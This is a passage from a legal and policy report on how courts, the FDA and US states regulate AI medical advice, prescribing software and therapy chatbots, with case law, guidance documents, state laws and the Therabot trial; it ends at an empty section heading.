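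Even so, the plaintiffs may not win these cases by showing that ChatGPT lacked a license. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman said that treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor had left her paralyzed. New York's highest court held that the lack of a license was not evidence of negligence, because it had not caused the injury. She had to prove that bad treatment had caused it. New York later changed its rule by statute, but the reasoning is hard to dismiss, because ChatGPT also lacks a license when its advice is good. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that the advice was careless or the product defective, and that this caused the harm.

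### Software that practices law

In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in wills and leases, was practicing law. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for an attorney, and an appeals court threw out the ruling. The disclaimer therefore protects such software in Texas because of a statute.

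Another federal appeals court reached the opposite result in *In re Reynoso* (2007), which involved a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The site advertised its knowledge of the law and chose which legal exemptions a customer should claim. The court held that the site's owner had practiced law without a license. The owner had argued that customers did the work themselves using software, but the software made choices a lawyer would make.

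The best-known recent case did not settle whether a chatbot that gives legal advice is breaking licensing law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, but it did not have to stop producing legal documents. An Illinois law firm had separately sued DoNotPay for practicing law without a license. A federal judge dismissed that suit in 2023 because the firm had not shown that it lost anything, a requirement that would not have applied to a licensing authority.

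In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law by helping a woman try to reopen a disability case she had already settled, and that it had to pay to respond to her filings. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. Licensing law usually protects the client, but this complaint comes from the client's opponent.

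### Is advice speech or conduct?

If a state ordered OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from answering questions about symptoms, the company could argue that advice is speech, which the First Amendment protects even when the speaker is paid. An order that bars advice on illness but not on gardening restricts speech based on its content. Courts usually strike down such a restriction unless the state can show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test known as strict scrutiny that few laws survive.

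The state would reply that it is regulating the practice of medicine, which is conduct, and that any effect on speech is incidental. A surgeon, for example, needs a license to operate even if she talks during the operation. This reply is weaker for a chatbot that only talks, because there is no separate conduct for the state to regulate unless giving advice to a patient counts as conduct in itself.

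The Supreme Court has made that last step harder. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law on pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. Licensed centers had to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, and unlicensed ones had to disclose that they were unlicensed. Lower courts had treated "professional speech" as a category with less protection. The Court refused, 5–4, to recognize that category. It left room for laws that require certain factual disclosures, and for regulation of professional conduct that incidentally affects speech, such as malpractice law and informed-consent rules for doctors. It also ruled against the notice for unlicensed centers as unjustified and too burdensome, so a state that wants disclaimers on chatbots has to show that they are needed and not too burdensome.

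In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Kaley Chiles, a counselor who used only conversation, challenged a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts upheld the law as a regulation of treatment. The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. It held that, as applied to Chiles, the law restricted speech according to viewpoint, since she could help a client accept a gender transition but not resist one. It sent the case back for a much stricter review. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states should be able to regulate harmful treatment even when the treatment is spoken.

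Chiles had a license and did not challenge the need for one, so the decision doesn't establish that anyone may offer therapy. Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that a law restricting talk therapy without favoring a viewpoint would raise a different and harder question. Appeals courts had already divided on similar questions. One upheld Florida's power to fine a health coach who sold personal dietary advice without a dietitian's license. Another held that Texas could not stop a veterinarian from advising pet owners by email about animals he had not examined.

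There is also some doubt about whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected Character Technologies' free-speech argument for dismissing a suit over a teenager's suicide, PhoneArena reported. That ruling came early in the case, and the parties then agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no appeals court reviewed the point. The doubt probably shouldn't worry companies much, because even if a model has no rights, its developer can claim a publisher's rights, and users have a right to receive information.

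States have clear authority to regulate acts such as prescribing a drug or ordering a scan. They can also punish people who falsely claim in commerce to hold a license, because the First Amendment doesn't protect commercial deception. Their power to require a license for advice alone is much less certain, and the same doubt applies to the bans on AI therapy chatbots counted in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

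### An encyclopedia, a rash and an AI doctor

The most useful test for advice comes from *Lowe v. SEC*, a 1985 case about investment newsletters. In a concurring opinion, Justice Byron White distinguished someone who handles a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client from someone who speaks to the public. A state can license the first, but licensing the second would be like licensing a newspaper. White's opinion is not binding, and it predates *NIFLA* and *Chiles*, but it fits most people's sense of what a professional does.

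The publisher of a medical encyclopedia clearly isn't practicing medicine, even if the encyclopedia describes ringworm, lists the drugs that cure it and gets the dose wrong, because the text is the same for every reader. This is still true if the encyclopedia is online and has a search box.

A general chatbot asked about a rash is the hard case. Suppose a man uploads a photograph, and the chatbot asks how long he has had the rash and whether it itches, then tells him that he probably has ringworm and should use an antifungal cream for two weeks. The answer is about his skin, so it looks like the judgment White had in mind. But the company has not agreed to look after him, the cream is available without a prescription, and a well-read friend could have told him the same thing. A state that tried to prohibit the answer would probably lose, at least if it could not show that such answers do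 serious harm. The state would have a stronger case the more the chatbot acted as his doctor, for example by following him for months and adjusting a prescription drug.

A product sold as an "AI doctor" is an even easier case for the state, at least at first. If the company claims that the product is a licensed physician, the state can stop the claim without proving that any advice was wrong. If the product also writes prescriptions, the state can treat that as conduct. But if the company renames it a "health companion," adds a disclaimer, removes the prescriptions and leaves the underlying model alone, the title violation disappears while a patient with a rash gets the same answer as before. A human healer could also study, pass the examination and get a license. An ordinary medical practice act offers the company no such route, so the law gives it a reason to deny that its product is competent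 and very little reason to prove its competence.

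## What does the FDA regulate, and what is left to the states?

Renaming an "AI doctor" a "health companion" can also change how the FDA treats it. The FDA regulates medical devices, and whether software is a device depends largely on how its maker intends people to use it. The agency infers that intent from labels, advertising, and what the product does, so a new name alone may not change whether the product is regulated as a device.

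### When is software a medical device?

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) reproduces the legal definition of a device, which covers any instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Software can also fit the definition, although the wording suggests hardware, and the same code may fit or not depending on its purpose. A program that estimates kidney function is a teaching aid when a publisher sells it to biology students, but it may be a device if the publisher sells it to clinics for adjusting drug doses.

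In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of the definition, including billing and scheduling programs, patient records, and healthy-lifestyle apps that have nothing to do with a disease. It also took out some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician decide what to do for a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on that exclusion. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify, which two law firms summarize in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

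1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's chart or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for its advice, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

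Software that fails a condition is still legal to sell, but it may need the FDA's review first.

A program that marks possible tumors on lung CT scans is a device, even if a radiologist looks at every scan. Its maker intends it to help detect disease, and it fails the first condition because it reads an image. The maker would usually seek clearance through the 510(k) process by showing that the program is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process instead. The riskiest devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

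A tool that suggests doses to a doctor may or may not be a device, depending on what it does. Suppose it takes a patient's weight, age and kidney function from the chart, applies the dosing table on the drug's label, and shows the doctor both the table and the calculation. It probably meets all four conditions, so it would not be a device. It would fail the first condition if it also analyzed a continuous heart tracing, and the fourth if it displayed only "40 mg" with no way to check where the number came from.

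Generative models make the fourth condition harder to apply. If the doctor asks for reasons, the model can write a clear explanation with references, but that explanation is more output from the same model and may not reflect how it arrived at the dose. The doctor can still compare the references with the drug's label. It is debatable whether that counts as reviewing the basis for the advice, though she could do little more to check a colleague's advice.

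A chatbot that renews prescriptions on its own fails the third and fourth conditions because it makes the decision instead of advising a professional. The other exclusions don't help it much. Forwarding a refill request to a clinic is administrative work, but deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood pressure drug is part of treating a disease. The CITI Program, a training organization, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory."

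The exemption therefore depends on having a clinician who can overrule the software. If the renewal service hired a doctor to check every request, it might no longer need the FDA's permission. Without a doctor, it needs that permission, and the state lacks the license holder it would normally hold responsible. This is why the FDA and the states are more likely to clash over autonomous software than over tools that doctors use.

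### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued earlier final guidance on the four conditions in 2022. Critics, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, argued that the guidance imposed limits not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. Under the January 6, 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. This helps the dosing tool, since there is often only one sensible dose.

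On the same day, the FDA revised its policy on general wellness products. It may now treat some noninvasive sensors that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose as wellness products, if their makers intend them only for wellness and the sensors don't guide medical care. A small change in wording can put a product outside the policy. A company can claim that its sleep and exercise tracker may help people live well with anxiety, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. Dosing advice would also put the tracker outside the policy, because the FDA does not count a product as a wellness product if people use its output to make treatment decisions.

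The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes two reasons the FDA does not regulate wellness software. If the software promotes a healthy lifestyle without reference to any disease, the statute excludes it. If it mentions a disease, as the anxiety tracker does, the FDA is only choosing not to enforce its rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. A company is safer relying on the statute, because the FDA can change its enforcement policy without Congress. MedTech Dive reported that in 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations, and that the company said it did not need to submit the feature for review.

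The next day the FDA withdrew a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the two revisions as a way to promote innovation in AI. But *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither revision specifically mentions AI and that the agency issued both without seeking public comment. The revisions mainly help wellness gadgets and tools that advise doctors, and they don't help a chatbot that makes treatment decisions by itself.

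### Getting updates approved in advance

Companies change software far more often than they change the design of a pacemaker. A maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For changes it can foresee, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the maker can then release the updates that the plan covers without applying again.

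The maker of the lung program might want to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. Its plan could name the test scans in advance, set the minimum share of tumors the new version must find, and cap the number of false alarms. The maker could release the new version if it passed; otherwise, hospitals would keep the old one. A version that also looked for liver tumors would need a new application, because the plan would not cover that use.

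Change control plans work less well when a product depends on someone else's model, because they are for updates that someone has tested, and a generative product can change without its maker doing anything. The company that retrained the hospital's telephone agent could plan for its own updates, but it could not describe a change that the model company had not announced. The Norwegian Directorate of Health noted that makers often have little information about how another company built and trained its model. It added that, by November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that keeps learning while in use.

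### Does device review fit generative AI?

Much of the case for licensing AI is that device review suits a tool with one maker and one job, such as the lung program, better than a general model. Each version of the lung program is fixed, so radiologists can mark the tumors on a thousand scans and count how many the program finds. A slight change in the question can change a general model's answer. Bressman (2026) wrote in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that such a model "sounds less like a medical device and more like a human practitioner." According to Bressman, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI model by April 2026, partly because companies worked hard to keep their products from counting as devices.

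The FDA agrees with part of this criticism. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as conceding that methods for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not work for generative products. The range of possible questions and answers may be too large to sample.

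The alternative that the FDA is considering would assess a product's competence in a way "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed." Standardized tests would first measure the product's medical knowledge and safety. Then the maker would check it under more realistic conditions, for example on past patients' records, with actors playing patients, or alongside clinicians who could not see its answers. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the general model it is built on.

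The amount of evidence a maker needed could depend on how independently the product acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be. The prescription chatbot would be at the most independent end of the scale, but its maker might need more evidence for a blood thinner than for an acne cream, because the consequences of a mistake would be much worse.

When a device uses another company's model, the FDA suggests that the model company could voluntarily file information about the model with the agency. The device maker could then refer to that file in its own application, with the model company's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its product was safe and effective. The device maker might learn more about the model this way, but only if the model company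 chose to take part.

The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for strong monitoring afterward, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That would resemble residency, in which doctors treat patients before anyone is sure they can work alone. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the agency will follow through, because it has suggested this trade for other devices and then been reluctant to make it.

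Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobbying group, argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review processes. Lenz's analysis partly supports AdvaMed, because the proposed tests are essentially checks that device makers already perform under other names, and most of the methods have precedents.

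Lenz also raises the harder problem of what the tests should measure performance against. The maker of the lung program can write down what it is supposed to do, such as finding tumors above a certain size. The maker of a chatbot that renews prescriptions for 50 named drugs can do something similar. This isn't possible for an assistant that answers any medical question, because nobody can list all the questions. The critics' objection is therefore strong for general assistants but fairly weak for generative products with a narrow job, such as prescription renewal.

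The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is not a draft policy, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance documents followed several years later. But the agency accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorized them. Its decisions on individual products could again set the rules before it issues guidance.

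By early November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating products by independence and consequences, but wants the agency to exclude software that is not legally a device. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, since developers are best placed to evaluate them.

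In October, the AMA published its own proposal for FDA oversight of generative AI, calling for a risk-based approach that would protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. This is consistent with the AMA's opposition to licensing AI as a physician. If AI is a tool, the FDA is the obvious agency to oversee it because the FDA already regulates tools, and state medical boards can keep regulating the doctors who use it.

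### Is prescribing software a device or a practitioner?

The FDA regulates medical products, and the states regulate the practice of medicine. For a surgical robot, the FDA decides whether a company may sell it, and a state decides who may operate on people with it. Federal law also stops the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on her own patients, even for a purpose the agency never reviewed. This division works because the robot and the surgeon are separate, but software that treats patients by itself acts as both the device and the practitioner. RAPS reported that at a meeting of the FDA's outside advisers on generative AI, some panel members questioned whether the agency should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

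Utah relies on this division. In its pilot with the company Doctronic, software renews prescriptions, and both the state and the company argue that the authority to prescribe comes from medical practice law, which is left to the states. Bressman counters that the software meets the definition of a device under FDA guidance. Bressman also takes the Healthy Technology Act, the pending bill that would let AI prescribe, as a sign that current law does not clearly allow it. The second argument is weaker, since legislators sometimes propose bills just to remove doubt.

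Utah can be right that prescribing is medical practice, and Bressman can also be right that the software is a device. A state can waive its own practice act but not federal device law, and FDA clearance does not allow a product to prescribe in a state that reserves prescribing for people. Under current law, Bressman probably has the better argument about the software, and a company that wants to sell an autonomous prescriber would need permission from both the FDA and the state.

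The FDA has not settled the matter. When Bressman wrote in April, the FDA had not commented publicly on the Utah pilot, and Doctronic said it had not been in contact with the agency. The risk scale in the FDA's August discussion paper includes software that acts with full autonomy, which implies that such software can be a device. But as Covington notes, the FDA also acknowledged that some or all of the generative AI now spreading through health care might fall outside its device oversight, without saying which products it meant. The FDA also declined to address whether its ideas would require new legal powers.

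It would be hard for anyone to force the FDA to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the agency to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Utah pilot could therefore continue for as long as the FDA did not intervene. But a company that built its business on the FDA's inaction would be taking a risk, because a new commissioner could decide to enforce the law.

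### When does federal law override state law?

A 1976 federal statute bars states from setting requirements for a medical device's safety or effectiveness that differ from federal requirements or add to them. This is called express preemption because Congress wrote the override into the statute. Under Supreme Court rulings, the extent to which the statute overrides state requirements depends on how the FDA reviewed the device.

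Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through 510(k) review, which compares a device with an older one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her suit go ahead because that review had not set specific federal requirements for the pacemaker's design. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

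*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had gone through premarket approval. It burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on its label. The Court ruled, eight to one, that the statute barred his claims, because a jury that found the approved design unsafe would in effect be imposing a state requirement on top of the federal one. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

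Most AI devices have reached the market through 510(k), so *Lohr* usually applies to them and patients can generally sue. Decision support that meets the four conditions is not a device, so the FDA does not regulate it, but the 1976 statute does not protect its maker from lawsuits. A company with an autonomous prescriber might prefer premarket approval, despite the delay and expense, because approval would make the product much harder to sue over.

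FDA approval could also make the product harder for a state to license. Suppose the FDA gave a prescription chatbot premarket approval, and a state then required it to pass the state's own safety test. The company would argue that federal law preempts the test as an additional requirement for a device, and the state would answer that it was licensing the practice of medicine. An FDA regulation supports the state by exempting the licensing of medicine and similar professions from preemption, but the agency wrote it with human practitioners in mind, and it is unclear whether a court would apply it to a license for the device itself. A state would probably be safer licensing the company, as the Cicero Institute proposes, and setting conditions on complaints, records and access to a human doctor instead of retesting the model.

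Some politicians want a much broader override of state law that would cover AI in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also called for a national law to replace conflicting state ones. The order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a particular law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law.

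The effect of any such ban on licensing would depend on its details. The House version spared state laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI, which would have protected a program like Utah's. It also spared general laws that treat AI the same way as comparable systems, so Pennsylvania could probably have kept using its practice act against chatbots. But a state that created a license only for AI, with its own tests and conditions, probably could not have enforced it for ten years.

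## How do states regulate digital therapeutics and therapy chatbots?

The FDA has for years allowed software to treat addiction and attention problems, and state laws hardly mention such software. Therapy chatbots are newer, and several states have banned them. The main legal difference is that patients usually get the older products through a licensed prescriber.

### Apps that need a prescription

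A digital therapeutic is software that delivers a treatment. In 2017 the FDA authorized Pear Therapeutics' reSET for adults in outpatient treatment for addiction to alcohol, cocaine, marijuana or stimulants. It is a 12-week course of lessons based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In its main trial, 40.3 percent of patients who used a desktop version alongside treatment met the test for abstinence, compared with 17.6 percent of those who had standard treatment alone. The software group could also win prizes for staying abstinent, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the lessons.

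Akili's EndeavorRx is a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The FDA authorized it in 2020 after a trial in which 348 children played either EndeavorRx or a word game for four weeks. The EndeavorRx group improved more on a computerized attention test, but parents' ratings of symptoms improved about equally in both groups.

Federal rules restrict a prescription device to practitioners whom state law allows to use it or order its use. Physicians can clearly prescribe reSET. Psychologists' authority to do so is less clear, because most states don't let them prescribe drugs and state practice acts for psychologists rarely mention software. A state could reasonably treat a course of CBT lessons as part of a psychologist's ordinary work.

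It is also unclear whether companies need a state license to distribute prescription software. Many states require a license to dispense or distribute prescription devices, but the rules assume that someone stores and ships physical goods. States have very little law written specifically for prescription software. Companies have commonly avoided the question by sending prescriptions through a pharmacy, which gives the patient an access code.

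Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance program for people with low incomes, is a bigger practical problem. A state that covers prescription drugs generally has to cover nearly every drug whose manufacturer signs a federal rebate agreement. No similar rule applies to software, so Pear had to persuade states one at a time to cover its products. Massachusetts and Oklahoma were among the few that agreed.

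Pear went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $1.6 billion, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and sold its assets for about $6 million. Its chief executive blamed insurers for refusing to pay. Insurers could answer that the evidence was too thin to justify the price, but either way, the FDA's permission and a doctor's prescription were not enough to keep the company in business. Later in 2023, Akili moved away from prescriptions and began selling directly to consumers. Medicare started paying clinicians in 2025 for supplying certain FDA-cleared mental health apps.

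### What the therapy chatbot laws forbid

A company can skip the prescriber, the pharmacy and most insurers by offering a chatbot straight to the public. Illinois responded with a ban in August 2025. Its law requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered in the state, and this expressly includes therapy provided by AI online. Licensed therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. They need written consent before using AI on recorded or transcribed sessions.

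Other states regulate different things, as the table shows. The details come from *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a comparison published by an app maker.

| State | What the law does | Whom it mainly binds | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Bars therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Anyone offering therapy, and therapists who use AI | Up to $10,000 |
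| Nevada | Bars claims that AI is a therapist or doctor, and AI "specifically programmed" to do a mental health professional's work | AI companies, schools and clinicians | Up to $15,000 |
| Utah | Requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and bars selling users' health information | Companies offering mental health chatbots | Up to $2,500 |
| Tennessee | Bars advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Anyone who makes the claim | $5,000 |
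| Rhode Island | Follows the Illinois law closely | Anyone offering therapy, and therapists who use AI | No dollar amount |

In November 2026, Ruder counted seven states with bans: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont, Tennessee, Colorado and Maine. These bans differ in what they allow companies to do. Vermont, like Illinois, requires a licensed professional to provide the therapy, while Tennessee's law is a single sentence about advertising. A company could apparently offer the same conversations in Tennessee if it stopped claiming that the chatbot was a professional. Moen, who lists only laws available from official sources, omits Colorado and Maine, but The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) also counts both among the states that acted that year.

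Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" covers a chatbot that clinicians have trained on therapy conversations. It probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI built to answer questions on almost anything, even though many people talk to it about their depression. The Illinois ban depends more on what a company offers. The state defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health, but it exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

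That exemption gives companies a reason to change their wording. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Earkick had stopped calling its mental health chatbot a counselor and started calling it a self-care tool. The company kept it available in Illinois. The maker of Ash, a therapy chatbot, blocked users in the state. A regulator would have to read the Earkick chatbot's conversations to know whether the new description was accurate.

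State agencies have to do most of the enforcement because the Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws don't let users sue. Tennessee does let them sue, through its consumer protection law. Therapy conversations are private, and a user who likes a chatbot has no reason to complain about it. An agency can open test accounts, as Pennsylvania's investigator did, but this works better for catching a chatbot that falsely claims a professional title than for discovering that one has slowly made someone's depression worse.

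### Labels instead of bans

Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them under a law that took effect in May 2025. A chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, when the person returns after seven days away, and whenever the person asks. Companies may not sell users' health information or target ads at them based on what they type. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defense.

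These rules address a difference between chatbots and therapists. A therapist could lose her license for selling a client's account of a panic attack to an advertiser, whereas a software company has no license. But users can't learn from the disclosure whether the treatment works.

A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require disclosure, protections for minors and a procedure for users in crisis. Some also forbid false claims about licensed services.

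California's version, SB 243, requires companies to have protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured people sue. In September 2026, the state added independent child-safety audits through SB 1119, which also gives children who suffer actual harm, and their parents, a right to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These audits could find failures that no user would report, but they would not assess whether a chatbot gives depressed adults good advice.

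### California signs one bill and vetoes another

California's legislature passed a bill similar to the Illinois law, SB 903, which took its title from the Illinois act, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. The Assembly had passed the bill 74–1, and the Senate had given final approval 40–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have let therapy providers use AI for support work such as scheduling, billing and notes. A licensed professional would have had to review and approve anything closer to treatment, including diagnoses, treatment plans and decisions about how urgently someone needed therapy. Companies could not have advertised companion chatbots as therapists. Licensing boards would have enforced these rules and could have sought injunctions. Therapists whose employers made them use a noncompliant tool would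 not have faced discipline for faults outside their control.

The bill had an exception for software that the FDA had "approved or cleared" to talk to patients in therapy, provided it complied with federal health privacy law. The exception covered only the conversation, so a professional still had to approve any therapeutic decision, and deciding what to say next to a depressed patient is arguably such a decision. The wording may also have excluded first-of-their-kind therapy chatbots. These would probably reach the market through De Novo review, as reSET and EndeavorRx did, and the FDA calls the result of that review neither approval nor clearance. A court might have overlooked the distinction, but an earlier version of the bill had avoided the problem by also covering "authorized" products.

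That earlier version exempted FDA-reviewed tools from the whole bill. Legislators removed the exemption because it made the narrower one redundant, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026).

Newsom vetoed SB 903 largely because of its limits on AI screening. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he considered the bill's restrictions too broad and singled out the requirement that a professional approve routine screening decisions. For example, if a clinic sent new patients a standard depression questionnaire, AI could have added up the answers and sent the score to a therapist, but a professional would have had to approve moving a patient with a high score to the front of the waiting list. Newsom invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgment.

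California's hospital and medical associations had made a similar complaint about screening tools. They also argued that the proposed ban on AI therapy was unnecessary because licensing law already prohibits such therapy. The Medical Board of California (2026) takes a compatible view of medicine, saying that only a licensed "natural person" may practice it in the state. If the associations are right, AI therapy remained illegal after the veto. But the law had done little to stop it. Woebot, a chatbot that delivered scripted CBT, launched in 2017 and served about 1.5 million people before its owner shut down the consumer app in 2025. The committee's analysis attributes the shutdown to trouble with FDA authorization and competition from models such as ChatGPT, not to action by a licensing board.

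Governor Newsom signed California's AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider keeps independent judgment when AI informs care. They also may not let AI independently perform work that requires a license. A hospital telephone agent that tells callers whether to come in would probably violate this rule if the state treats its triage as licensed work. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is not a clinic, so these requirements appear not to cover it. A separate part of the law extends medical confidentiality rules to health care chatbots.

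Clinicians may find it hard to exercise their judgment in practice. Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that it would have made the Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards. He signed SB 503, which requires companies and health care providers to look for biased effects in clinical AI and reduce them. A California psychiatrist therefore has a stronger claim to the final decision than before, but no new protection if her employer punishes her for overriding AI.

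### What the Therabot trial found

A few months before Illinois passed its ban, researchers published the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot, a model trained on therapy conversations the team wrote, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

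After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale that runs to 27. Standardized effect sizes, which divide the difference between the groups by the spread of scores, ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 across the three conditions over eight weeks. Researchers usually consider 0.8 large. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a therapist.

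The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to beat because people on it get no attention and may put off other ways of helping themselves. The trial therefore doesn't show that Therabot works better than a workbook, a scripted app or a weekly call from a volunteer. It also doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because no participant was assigned to one.

Staff also monitored the trial closely, reading the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. Twenty-eight interventions among 106 people is a lot for a product a company might want to offer to millions. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can help under supervision, but only weak evidence about what would happen if a company released the same chatbot without monitoring.

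Evidence for older chatbots is more modest. A trial of Woebot lasted two weeks and had 70 participants, all college students. The California committee's analysis describes small to moderate benefits from chatbots like Woebot, mostly among people with mild or moderate problems. It would be a mistake to apply those results to someone in crisis or to assume that a scripted program from 2017 sets the limit on what a current model can do.

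### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had authorized. It described a hypothetical adult with major depression who doesn't want to see a therapist and whose doctor prescribes a therapy chatbot instead. It then changed the case, first removing the prescription, then letting the chatbot diagnose the patient, and later offering the product to children.

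The FDA advisory panel saw a benefit in reaching people who get no care. It also wanted convincing clinical trials, monitoring after release, and a dependable way to bring in a human when a patient might be suicidal. Members were more cautious when the example involved no doctor or younger patients. The panel's advice did not bind the FDA.

In the first version of the case, the prescription means that a doctor has checked that the patient has depression and not a condition that can look similar, such as a thyroid disorder or bipolar disorder. It also means that someone will see the patient again. Without the prescription, the chatbot has to handle the diagnosis and follow-up, or they don't get done.

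### Who gets help under these laws?

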